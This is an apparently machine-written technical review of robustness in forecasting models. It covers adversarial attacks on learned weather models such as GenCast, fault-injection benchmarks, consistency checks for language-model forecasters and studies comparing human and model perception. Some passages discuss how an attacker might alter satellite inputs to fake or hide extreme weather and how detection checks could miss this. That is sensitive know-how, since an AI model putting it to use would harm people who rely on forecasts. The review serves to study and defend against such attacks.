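Forecasting centres already reject readings that differ greatly from their neighbours or from the expected value, but these checks are too coarse to detect such small changes. Imgrund and colleagues therefore considered a more sensitive check, the chi-square test for variance. It divides each error by its usual standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum is much larger than the number of values, the data contain extra noise.

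They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal noise is constant and known exactly. They then calculated how often the test would detect each attack at the noise level needed to create a false extreme.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Two-level attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

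These rates do not apply to the largest changes, such as the extra 30.7 metres per second of wind, because those needed about three times as much noise. The published results also omit the test's false-alarm rate. If the test flagged 3% of unaltered states, a detection rate of 3% would not show that it can tell altered states from unaltered ones.

The detection rates are hard to reconcile with the stated budget. If the perturbation's standard deviation is 0.25% of the background error's, it increases the total variance by only 0.0025², or about 0.0006%. The variance of five million independent noise values differs by about 0.06% from one sample to the next by chance, so the test could not detect any attack of this size. Yet it detected 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks, which on average needed less than 0.25%.

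The 0.25% may be the increase in the total standard deviation. The perturbation itself would then be √(1.0025² − 1), or about 7% of the background error, which is 28 times larger than 0.25%. Alternatively, the detection calculation may have added the standard deviations instead of the variances. If the background error were 0.5 °C, a false heat wave would need typical changes of 0.0004 °C or 0.02 °C, depending on the explanation. Both are far too small for a person to notice, but anyone repeating the test should first use the published code to settle the question.

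The chi-square test also does not account for the pattern of the changes. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that checks for physical consistency might work better, because the attack does not enforce the physical relationships between temperature, pressure and wind. Ordinary measurement errors break these relationships too, so such checks would raise some false alarms.

### From an altered analysis to a real attack

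A real attacker could not edit the analysis directly and would have to work out which false satellite readings would produce the same changes. Satellites mostly measure radiation at various wavelengths, and the assimilation software infers temperature and humidity from those measurements and its other inputs. One satellite's operator probably cannot set five million values independently, so some of the patterns the attack found may be impossible to produce this way.

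Imgrund and colleagues consider their limits on the noise a fair substitute for this step. They also expect future models to forecast directly from observations, as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP does. An attacker could then compute the gradient for each reading without working backwards from the analysis.

Another difficulty, which Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker has to alter the readings before the final analysis exists, so the perturbation must be based on a forecast of that analysis. By the paper's definition, the typical error of such a forecast is at least the background error, which is 14 to 400 times as large as the perturbation, depending on how the budget is interpreted. The published algorithm takes the actual states as input. Imgrund and colleagues do not report how well a perturbation works when it is computed from a predicted state, and testing this would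 be one of the most useful experiments to add.

The attacker also has to keep the forecast false as it is updated. With a new forecast every 12 hours, three more would be issued between an attack two days ahead and the target time, and an unaltered one could reveal the deception. The later perturbations would have less time to grow and might have to be larger. But each analysis builds on a short forecast from the previous one, so earlier changes may carry over, and an attacker could perhaps spread a smaller alteration over several days.

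The attack would become much harder if developers stopped publishing their models' parameters. An attacker could still query the model as a black box, but even 1,000 queries, which is few for such an attack, would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a copy on the published forecasts, but this would also be slow because the attacker does not choose the inputs. Forecasting centres statistically correct their models' output before using it, but Imgrund and colleagues think this is unlikely to undo the attack, since the corrections start from the false forecast.

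Because of these obstacles, the experiment is much stronger evidence about GenCast than about the danger to a forecasting centre today. It shows that tiny changes to the model's input can create or hide an extreme event in its forecasts, but no one has shown that a satellite operator could produce those changes. Imgrund and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, recommending that large-scale use of such models be delayed unless the data sources can be fully trusted.

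### Would a physics-based model move too?

To find out whether the attack exploits a real instability in the atmosphere or a fault in GenCast, someone would have to start a physics-based model from the altered analysis and see whether its forecast also shifts Katrina away from New Orleans. Imgrund and colleagues discuss checking GenCast's forecasts against a physics-based model but did not run one from an altered state, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

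Indirect evidence suggests that the largest effects come at least partly from GenCast itself. Forecasting centres start their physics-based ensembles from perturbations about as large as the whole uncertainty in the analysis, including some chosen because they grow quickly, yet the ensemble members do not normally differ by 25 °C after two days. However, the centres choose those fast-growing perturbations for growth over large regions, and a search aimed at one city might find a more harmful one. Vonich and Hakim's results with GraphCast also suggest model faults, since much of the benefit from their optimised starting states disappeared when they used the same states in Pangu-Weather.

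*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to search for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere that would alter rainfall. It contrasts these with adversarial perturbations, which it says "exploit model artifacts". This is reasonable to expect, but it needs to be tested in a physics-based model.

Such a test should include several random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial one, to check whether the adversarial pattern moves the hurricane much further than they do. In Selz and Craig's experiments, even tiny perturbations changed ICON's forecast within hours, so any pattern will make some difference.

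The answer also matters for defence, because a physics-based model unaffected by the perturbation could serve as an independent check on the learned one. If it responds in the same way, both forecasts will be wrong, and running it from the same analysis will give false reassurance.

### Other attacks on weather models

Four other attacks used different models and limits. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at a chosen place while leaving the rest of the map alone. Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet with a method they call WAAPO. Deng's *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes Cyc-Attack, which alters the cyclone track that a second program derives from a weather forecast. Froelich and Engelke attacked cyclone forecasts in the operational version of GraphCast.

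| Attack | Target | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | CLCRN (a regional model) and an adapted FourCastNet | 2.5 standard deviations per value, with penalties that favour fine detail | Local forecasts moved towards chosen values with small average changes |
| WAAPO | FourCastNet, 0.25° grid | One variable or one region, with penalties for roughness and unrealistic values | Forecasts changed strongly, but the regional attack missed its target |
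| Cyc-Attack | Weather forecasts used for cyclone tracking | Subtle changes to the forecast | False cyclone tracks |
| Froelich and Engelke | Operational GraphCast, 0.25° grid | Standard adversarial attacks | Controlled tracks, but unrealistic gradients |

FABLE uses a wavelet transform, which separates data into broad averages and fine differences. If two neighbouring temperatures are 10 and 12 °C, changing them to 10.2 and 11.8 °C narrows their difference but keeps their average at 11 °C, while changing them to 10.2 and 12.2 °C raises the average. FABLE favours changes of the first kind, in both space and time, because they better preserve the large-scale pattern.

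On standardised ERA5 temperatures, the limit of 2.5 would allow a change of about 53 °C in a single value. FABLE's actual changes were much smaller, averaging about 0.18 °C if the published distances are averages per value, as they appear to be. That is less than half the average change made by ALA, an older attack that Deng and colleagues adapted for comparison. But FABLE left nearly five times as much error at the target as ALA and disturbed the rest of the map more. On North American temperatures, FABLE had almost the same accuracy at the target as ALA and disturbed the rest of the map about half as much.

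Deng and colleagues also tried three anomaly detectors on the altered ERA5 temperatures. One caught only 7% of the inputs FABLE had altered, and another caught 53%. The third, an isolation forest, caught 95%, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and clean inputs, the isolation forest flagged about half of the clean ones, which would make it useless in daily operation.

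FABLE provides less evidence than the GenCast study about the models that forecasting centres run. The adapted FourCastNet took past values of a single variable as input, so there were no other weather variables that could conflict with a false temperature. It predicted the next three days in one pass, without using its own output as input, on a grid with cells about 600 km wide at the equator.

WAAPO's perturbations are larger than they first appear. Arif and colleagues report that the version limited to near-surface temperature had 0.565 times the total size of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the regional version 0.105 times. But the noise covered all 20 variables across the world, while WAAPO changed only one, so the typical change to that variable was 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. This is about 16 °C, using the standard deviation of 21 °C that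 Deng and colleagues give for ERA5 temperatures. The same calculation for the South American region gives about 12 °C.

These changes are sizeable compared with normal variation, and a basic quality check should catch many of them. Even so, the regional attack did not produce the intended temperatures over South America. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information between neighbouring regions. The GenCast attack avoided this limitation by altering inputs across the whole globe to change the forecast in one place.

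Cyc-Attack starts at a later stage, by changing the weather forecast itself. An attacker would need access to the forecasting centre's output to do this, not only to a data source. The attack is hard to optimise because cyclones are rare. If a storm occupies one of 65,160 grid points, its presence barely changes a loss that weights all points equally. Deng therefore uses a loss designed for such imbalance and enlarges the area that counts as the storm's position. The false forecasts can then guide the training of another model that alters the weather model's inputs.

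Froelich and Engelke instead wanted to generate realistic examples of severe cyclones, so the unrealistic gradients in temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) were a failure for them. The problem remained in a version of GraphCast fine-tuned with a loss that otherwise improves small-scale features. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear whether a forecaster would notice the difference.

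A blurred cyclone could make a forecaster doubt an attacked forecast, but this would not have helped much in the GenCast tests. Their one-degree grid, with points about 110 km apart at the equator, is too coarse to show the sharp gradients near a cyclone's centre. Amphan's decay looked believable in these tests but might look less so at GraphCast's finer resolution.

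## Testing with ordinary faults and rewordings

Most wrong inputs come from faults rather than attackers. To test for faults, a tester can use records of past faults to choose which changes to try, without searching for the worst one.

### Building a fault test

A feed's maintenance log and archived data show which faults it has had, how long they lasted and how large they were. The tester takes correct past inputs, adds one fault at a time at several severities, and runs the model on the original and altered inputs. The forecasts have the same known outcome, so any difference between their errors comes from the fault.

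| Fault | How to inject it | Possible severities |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Delete a block of readings and fill the gap as the live system would | 1, 6 and 24 hours |
| Stuck sensor | Repeat one reading | 1, 6 and 24 hours |
| Drift | Add an error that grows steadily | 0.2, 0.5 and 2 °C by the end |
| Time shift | Move a series earlier or later | 15 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day |
| Unit error | Convert readings to the wrong unit | One sensor, one site, the whole feed |
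| Broken link between channels | Swap two related series, or delay one of them | One pair, several pairs |

How software fills in a missing value can matter more than the gap itself. If it enters zero for missing electricity demand, the input looks like a blackout. Some gaps last for months. The Guardian cites reports that staff cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to launch fewer weather balloons, although the agency's spokesperson disputes that data are lacking. A tester could simulate such a loss by removing some balloon reports before data assimilation.

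Unit errors are usually too large to count as perturbations, but they can look believable. A wind of 10 metres per second is 19.4 knots, and if a model reads 19.4 as metres per second, the value is still plausible for a windy day. Broken links between series are also hard to notice, because each series looks normal on its own.

The test should include a simple baseline, such as repeating last week's value. In an invented example, a demand model has an error of 300 megawatts on clean inputs and the baseline has an error of 900. When a meter sticks, the model's error rises to 600 megawatts after 6 hours and 1,400 after 24. The baseline's error stays at 900 because it uses a reading from before the fault. If the model's error grows steadily between those two points, the operator should switch to the baseline after about 13 hours. A drift that began two weeks ago would affect the baseline too,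 so the tester has to give the model and the baseline the same faulty feed.

### The TS-Fault benchmark

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, ran a large test of this kind on 21 forecasters, ranging from simple statistical rules to the time-series foundation models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. They used four datasets from electricity transformers, one of electricity consumption and one of weather. Each forecaster read 336 values and predicted the next 96. The faults came in four modes:

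| Fault mode | Change to the input | Median increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or brief offset, also shifted or stretched in time | 3.7% |
| Dependency fracture | Related series respond to one event with the wrong delay, strength or sign | 0.1% |
| Regime change with gaps | A new trend, cycle and noise level, with blocks of readings missing around the change | About 18,000% |
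| Cascading sensor failure | A sensor drifts, sticks, saturates or loses precision, and its error spreads to related series | About 1,400% |

With five severities for each mode, this made 120 combinations of dataset, mode and severity. Each had 20 pairs of clean and faulted inputs.

Zhao and colleagues placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast. They favoured parts of the input near a change in pattern or a daily peak, parts that varied strongly, and parts whose removal changed a reference model's forecast most. Their results therefore apply to badly timed faults. An operator who wants to know the average harm should also inject faults at random times.

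One of their measures is the robustness ratio, the mean squared error on faulted inputs divided by the mean squared error on clean ones. A ratio of 1 means the faults did not change the error, and Zhao and colleagues call a ratio of 10 or more a catastrophic failure. They counted 884 catastrophic failures. Regime changes caused 537 and cascading failures caused 347, each out of 625 combinations of model, dataset and severity. Shocks and dependency fractures caused none.

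The table gives results for nine of the forecasters. The ratio is an average over the six datasets, so it can differ from the faulted error divided by the clean error shown here.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Faulted error | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| TCN (a convolutional network) | 0.874 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| N-BEATS (a lightweight network) | 0.449 | 21.6 | 54.6 |
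| FEDformer (a transformer) | 1.072 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Naive (repeats the last reading) | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |

The three foundation models had the highest ratios and the highest errors on faulted data of all 21 models. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so only TimesFM fits Zhao and colleagues' description of the three as top-tier.

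### How a small clean error inflates the ratio

N-BEATS was more accurate than FEDformer on both clean and faulted inputs, but its ratio is more than twice as high because its clean error, the denominator, is so small. An operator who chose the forecaster with the lower ratio would pick the less accurate one.

The effect is much stronger for electricity consumption. TimesFM had a faulted error of 214.2, which was 25% higher than Naive's 171.3. But its clean error was only about 0.10, compared with 2.0 for Naive, so its ratio of faulted to clean error was 2,090, while Naive's was 85. Without this dataset, TimesFM's average ratio would be 248 instead of 555.

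The same problem affects the paper's main finding, that models with better clean accuracy are less robust. Zhao and colleagues ranked the forecasters by clean error and by the median percentage increase in error under faults. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.544, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Like the ratio, a percentage increase divides by the clean error. Replacing the percentage increase with the mean error under faults gives a correlation of about +0.05, which is practically no relation.

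Using the median also distorts the results. Shocks and dependency fractures make up half of the 120 combinations and do little harm, so the median falls near the boundary between mild and severe cases and represents neither group well. Naive ranked fourth for robustness on this measure, although it had the fourth-highest faulted error.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the clean and faulted rankings for each fault mode. It was high for shocks (0.93) and dependency fractures (0.95), but near zero for regime changes (0.03) and cascading failures (0.06). Clean accuracy is therefore a good guide to performance under the milder faults, but not under the severe ones. The results do not show that choosing an accurate model makes severe faults more dangerous.

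### Is pretraining to blame?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that foundation models rely on patterns from pretraining, such as regular cycles and smooth curves, and cannot adapt when a fault breaks those patterns. But neither a lack of pretraining nor the ability to adapt protected the simple forecasters. Naive has no training at all, and the statistical methods ARIMA and ETS are refitted to every input window, yet all three had errors between 121 and 130 on faulted inputs, far above those of most of the trained networks.

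A simpler explanation is that these forecasters follow the latest readings. TS-Fault changes only the input, so the correct forecast is still what happened in the original record. If the input contains a false upward trend, a forecaster that continues the trend is wrong, and so is one that repeats the last value. In a real regime change, the future would change too, and continuing the new trend might be right. The regime-change mode therefore resembles a corrupted feed more than it resembles Zhao and colleagues' example of a power grid entering emergency operation.

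The foundation models still did 18% to 28% worse than Naive. They may have extended the false trend, whereas Naive only repeated the last reading. Many recent forecasting models also rescale each input window by its own mean and spread and undo the scaling at the end, so a false level in the input produces a false level in the forecast.

Zhao and colleagues think the LSTM did well because recurrent networks smooth out faults as they process the series. It may also have helped that an LSTM keeps its internal state between −1 and 1, which limits its output however extreme the input is. A forecaster that ignored its input and always predicted the historical average would have a perfect ratio of 1, so the test should include one for comparison.

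The limit on the output matters because the severe faults are very large. If the series are standardised, as is usual for these datasets, Naive's errors imply that regime changes and cascading failures moved the last reading by a root mean square of about 16 standard deviations, and by nearly 5 even at the mildest severity. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 8 °C, the smaller figure is almost 40 °C, and a basic range check would reject many such readings. The benchmark's severe modes are therefore a poor test of robustness to small input changes. Repeating the test with every input capped at, say, four standard deviations would show how much of the LSTM's advantage remains.

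### A test with better inputs

A data provider may also change a feed to improve it. The readings are then correct but differ from those the model was trained on. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, for example, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested the learned models before the change took effect.

The test covered 21 January to 20 March 2026. The physics-based forecasts improved with the new analysis, so worse data cannot explain the poorer forecasts from the fine-tuned models, GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS.

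GraphCast's average temperature bias over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but its six-day forecasts at the 850 hPa level, roughly 1.5 km up, became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors grew there. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think the new treatment of sea ice could be the cause. A fault test should map errors as well as average them, because averages can hide regional changes like these. It should also cover more than one season, since two winter months cannot show how the models would respond to the new treatment of summer sea ice.

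The loss of accuracy led ECMWF to retrain AIFS and stop running the four external models in real time. Those four were also becoming outdated, since Aurora and Pangu-Weather do not forecast precipitation and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had already produced newer probabilistic models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations should expect similar effects if they fine-tune models on ECMWF's analyses.

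### Rewording a question

Some forecasting systems are language models that take a question, such as "Will the central bank raise interest rates by December?", and return a probability. For these models, the closest equivalent of a small perturbation is rewording the question without changing its meaning. Rewording should not change the probability, so a tester can detect a fault without waiting for the outcome.

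Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to ten logical rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A language model then generated negations, rewordings and combinations of these questions, and a further check removed any that lacked the intended meaning. The forecaster answered every question separately.

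To measure an inconsistency, they calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. A bettor can sell it a one-dollar ticket on each for $1.10 in total, and has to pay out only one dollar whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this bet. If p is the probability given to the event and q the probability given to its negation, the violation is

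−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p + q = 1. For answers of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failure. Answers of 2% and 94% miss the correct total by only 4 percentage points, but they also fail, with a violation of 0.011, because a small difference in probability can multiply the odds near 0% or 100%.

The next table covers five of the ten checks. It shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each one and how closely violations of that check were related to forecasting error across all the models tested. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). In each cell, the first number is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions from the news.

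| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Same meaning, same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

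o1-mini failed the rewording check more than half of the time. Newer models may do better, but the high rate shows why a single wording is not enough. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with wording, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two answers typically differ by about 7 points even when the wording is identical. The tester should therefore repeat the original question several times and count only the extra variation that rewording causes.

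Consistency with conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, and consistency under rewording was a much weaker predictor. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations might not hold within a group of similar models. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the rewording, negation and evidence checks but is useless. A constant forecast has the same advantage in TS-Fault.

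Paleka and colleagues also tried to correct the inconsistencies with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree with one another. This made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They have published another 3,000 checks built on questions about events up to 2028, which testers can use without waiting for the outcomes.

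### Small faults and record-breaking weather

A model that ignores unusual readings does well in a fault test, but unusual readings are sometimes correct. During a record heat wave, working thermometers may report temperatures higher than any in the model's training data. Capping temperatures at the historical maximum would remove some faults but also hide the heat wave. Testers therefore need to measure performance in unprecedented conditions separately.

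Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this for heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, counting every grid cell and time separately, so a single heat wave contributed many.

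GraphCast and FuXi, another learned global model, forecast temperature more accurately overall than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the models extrapolate poorly.

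Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C. If a tester keeps only the days above 40 °C, their average is about 41.1 °C, so the forecast looks 3.1 °C too low. On days above 42 °C, it looks 4.7 °C too low. GraphCast and similar models train on squared or absolute error, so they tend to forecast the middle of the range, while HRES gives one possible course of the weather.

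Scoring only the observed records also ignores false alarms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore ran two further comparisons. One used only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and the other weighed missed records against false alarms. HRES did better in both.

Later studies give a less clear result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on the same data from 2022. HRES tended to do best when scored only on the observed records, but the learned models generally did better on scores that covered all days but emphasised extremes. The learned models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly gave false alarms. The all-day scores are not neutral either, because one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

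Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because each one gives a probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines 2022 forecasts. In these, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for an operational version of GenCast and 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

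Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that learned ensembles forecast heat and cold records better than ECMWF's ensemble at almost every lead time. Their advantage for heat grew as the weather went further beyond the old record, so poor extrapolation in a single-value model does not mean that every learned model extrapolates poorly. For wind, the advantage shrank at longer lead times and for larger margins over the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues also rescored the older single-value forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of the models.

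## Comparing the model's failures with human perception

A natural reaction to the panda picture is that no person would call it a gibbon. That reaction combines three claims, and each needs its own test:

- People would notice the change. To test this, a researcher shows them clean and altered versions and asks which is which.
- People would be unaffected by the change. Here the researcher compares their answers to the two versions, whether or not they notice a difference.
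- People do not make the errors that the model makes. This requires giving both the same difficult inputs and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

People can notice a change without it affecting their answer, and it can affect their answer without their noticing it. Someone may see speckles all over a photograph and still recognise the dog, or see nothing odd and still lean slightly towards a wrong answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from images, where the right answer is usually obvious and each trial takes only seconds.

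### Recognising distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three image classifiers on twelve types of distortion, including blur, noise and rotation. Most experiments had five or six participants, with 82,880 answers in total. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The short viewing time was meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which these networks lack.

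People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures, but people were clearly more accurate when the pictures were noisy, blurred or rotated. The networks also became biased towards particular answers. ResNet-152, for example, classified almost every very noisy picture as a bottle.

Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did little better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look similar to a person. Even networks trained on eight distortions reached only 11–14% accuracy on a type of noise left out of their training, where guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. This is a reason to test a forecasting model on each type of fault separately, even after training it on several others.

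### Shape against texture

One proposed explanation is that networks and people use different features of the picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The full study had nine experiments, in which 97 participants gave 48,560 answers. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and again chose from 16 categories.

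When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (CNN), and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other CNNs. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The instructions told participants there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured a preference rather than an error rate.

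The preference depended heavily on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in the training photographs with the styles of random paintings, the share of ResNet-50's decisions that followed shape rose to 81%. The network also became more accurate under every distortion they tried except blur.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues distorts the result, so they instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much people and networks depended on each. CNNs relied mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline, such as an ear), and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

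The pattern also varied by field. Models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for remote sensing more on texture. Solar forecasts use satellite images, so a finding about ordinary photographs may not apply to these forecasts.

### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make completely different mistakes. *Error consistency* measures how often they are both right or both wrong on the same picture, corrected for chance:

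error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 95% of pictures. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures by chance, so their consistency is 0. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 95% and the consistency is about 0.47. If they share all of them, the consistency is 1.

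On this measure, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that CNNs agreed closely with one another, but agreed with people little more than chance would predict. In a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and collected 85,120 human answers. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and they chose among 16 categories.

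By then the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but a substantial gap in error consistency remained. More robust models made errors that were more human-like on five sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other 12. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, came closest to people overall.

Networks could resemble people in one way but not in another. Those with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape, as people do, but performed worse under random distortions.

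Geirhos and colleagues also found that two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures shared more errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures. Weather models trained on ERA5 may share errors for the same reason, even if their designs differ.

### Do newer models err more like people?

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers from 2021. They grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy, because the same numerical setting can be mild for one distortion and severe for another. They left the hardest group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing there.

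They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. For example, if error consistency averages 0.5 between two people and 0.3 between a model and a person, the ratio is 0.6. Without this step, a low score could simply mean that people disagree with each other.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, were the most consistently human-like. CNNs behaved more like people than vision transformers (a newer design) did under moderate distortion, but the order reversed under severe distortion. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems.

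Other recent work gives only indirect evidence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that 111 of the networks it examined had human-level accuracy on a standard set of photographs and four did better than people, but the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting activity in the primate visual system. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that newer multimodal models described complex scenes much as people do, while older models did far worse. This does not show that the newer models' remaining errors occur on the same pictures as people's errors.

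### Adversarial pictures shown for a moment

None of these distortions came from an attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people. They computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, with a filter in front of each to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze.

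The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The perturbation could change each pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range. This was large enough to notice, but too small to change what people generally saw when they had unlimited time.

A visible perturbation might reduce accuracy simply by making the picture messier. To control for this, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but destroyed its match with the picture. On two networks they had not used to compute the perturbations, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

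People's accuracy also fell. There were 91 results, with some people tested on more than one group of pictures. In 69 results, accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than on clean pictures, and in 61 it was lower than with the same perturbation turned upside down. A later summary in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) puts the average drop from clean pictures at less than 10%.

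In another test, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's target more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbation did more than hide information.

People in this experiment could notice the change and still be affected by it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtler changes also influence both people and networks. People can be influenced without mistaking what a picture shows. For example, when asked which of two pictures of a vase looks more like a cat, they might choose the altered one slightly more often without thinking that either shows a cat.

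A strong enough attack may make the picture itself ambiguous, so that the original label is no longer clearly right. Suppose a network gives the wrong label to 30 of 100 attacked pictures, and careful human viewers also reject the original label for 12 of them. Only the other 18 are clear failures of the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) includes a human evaluation in its study of how robust classifiers can become. In weather forecasting, where a small change in the inputs may alter the real outcome, a physics-based model has to replace the human viewers.

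### Guessing what the network answered

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments on whether people can predict a network's mistakes. The experiments recruited 1,800 people online, 400 for the last and 200 for each of the others. In most experiments, participants saw a picture that had fooled a network and guessed which label the network had given it. The picture stayed on the screen until they answered.

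Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was at least 81% in every experiment. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement, which gives a very different impression.

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
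| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
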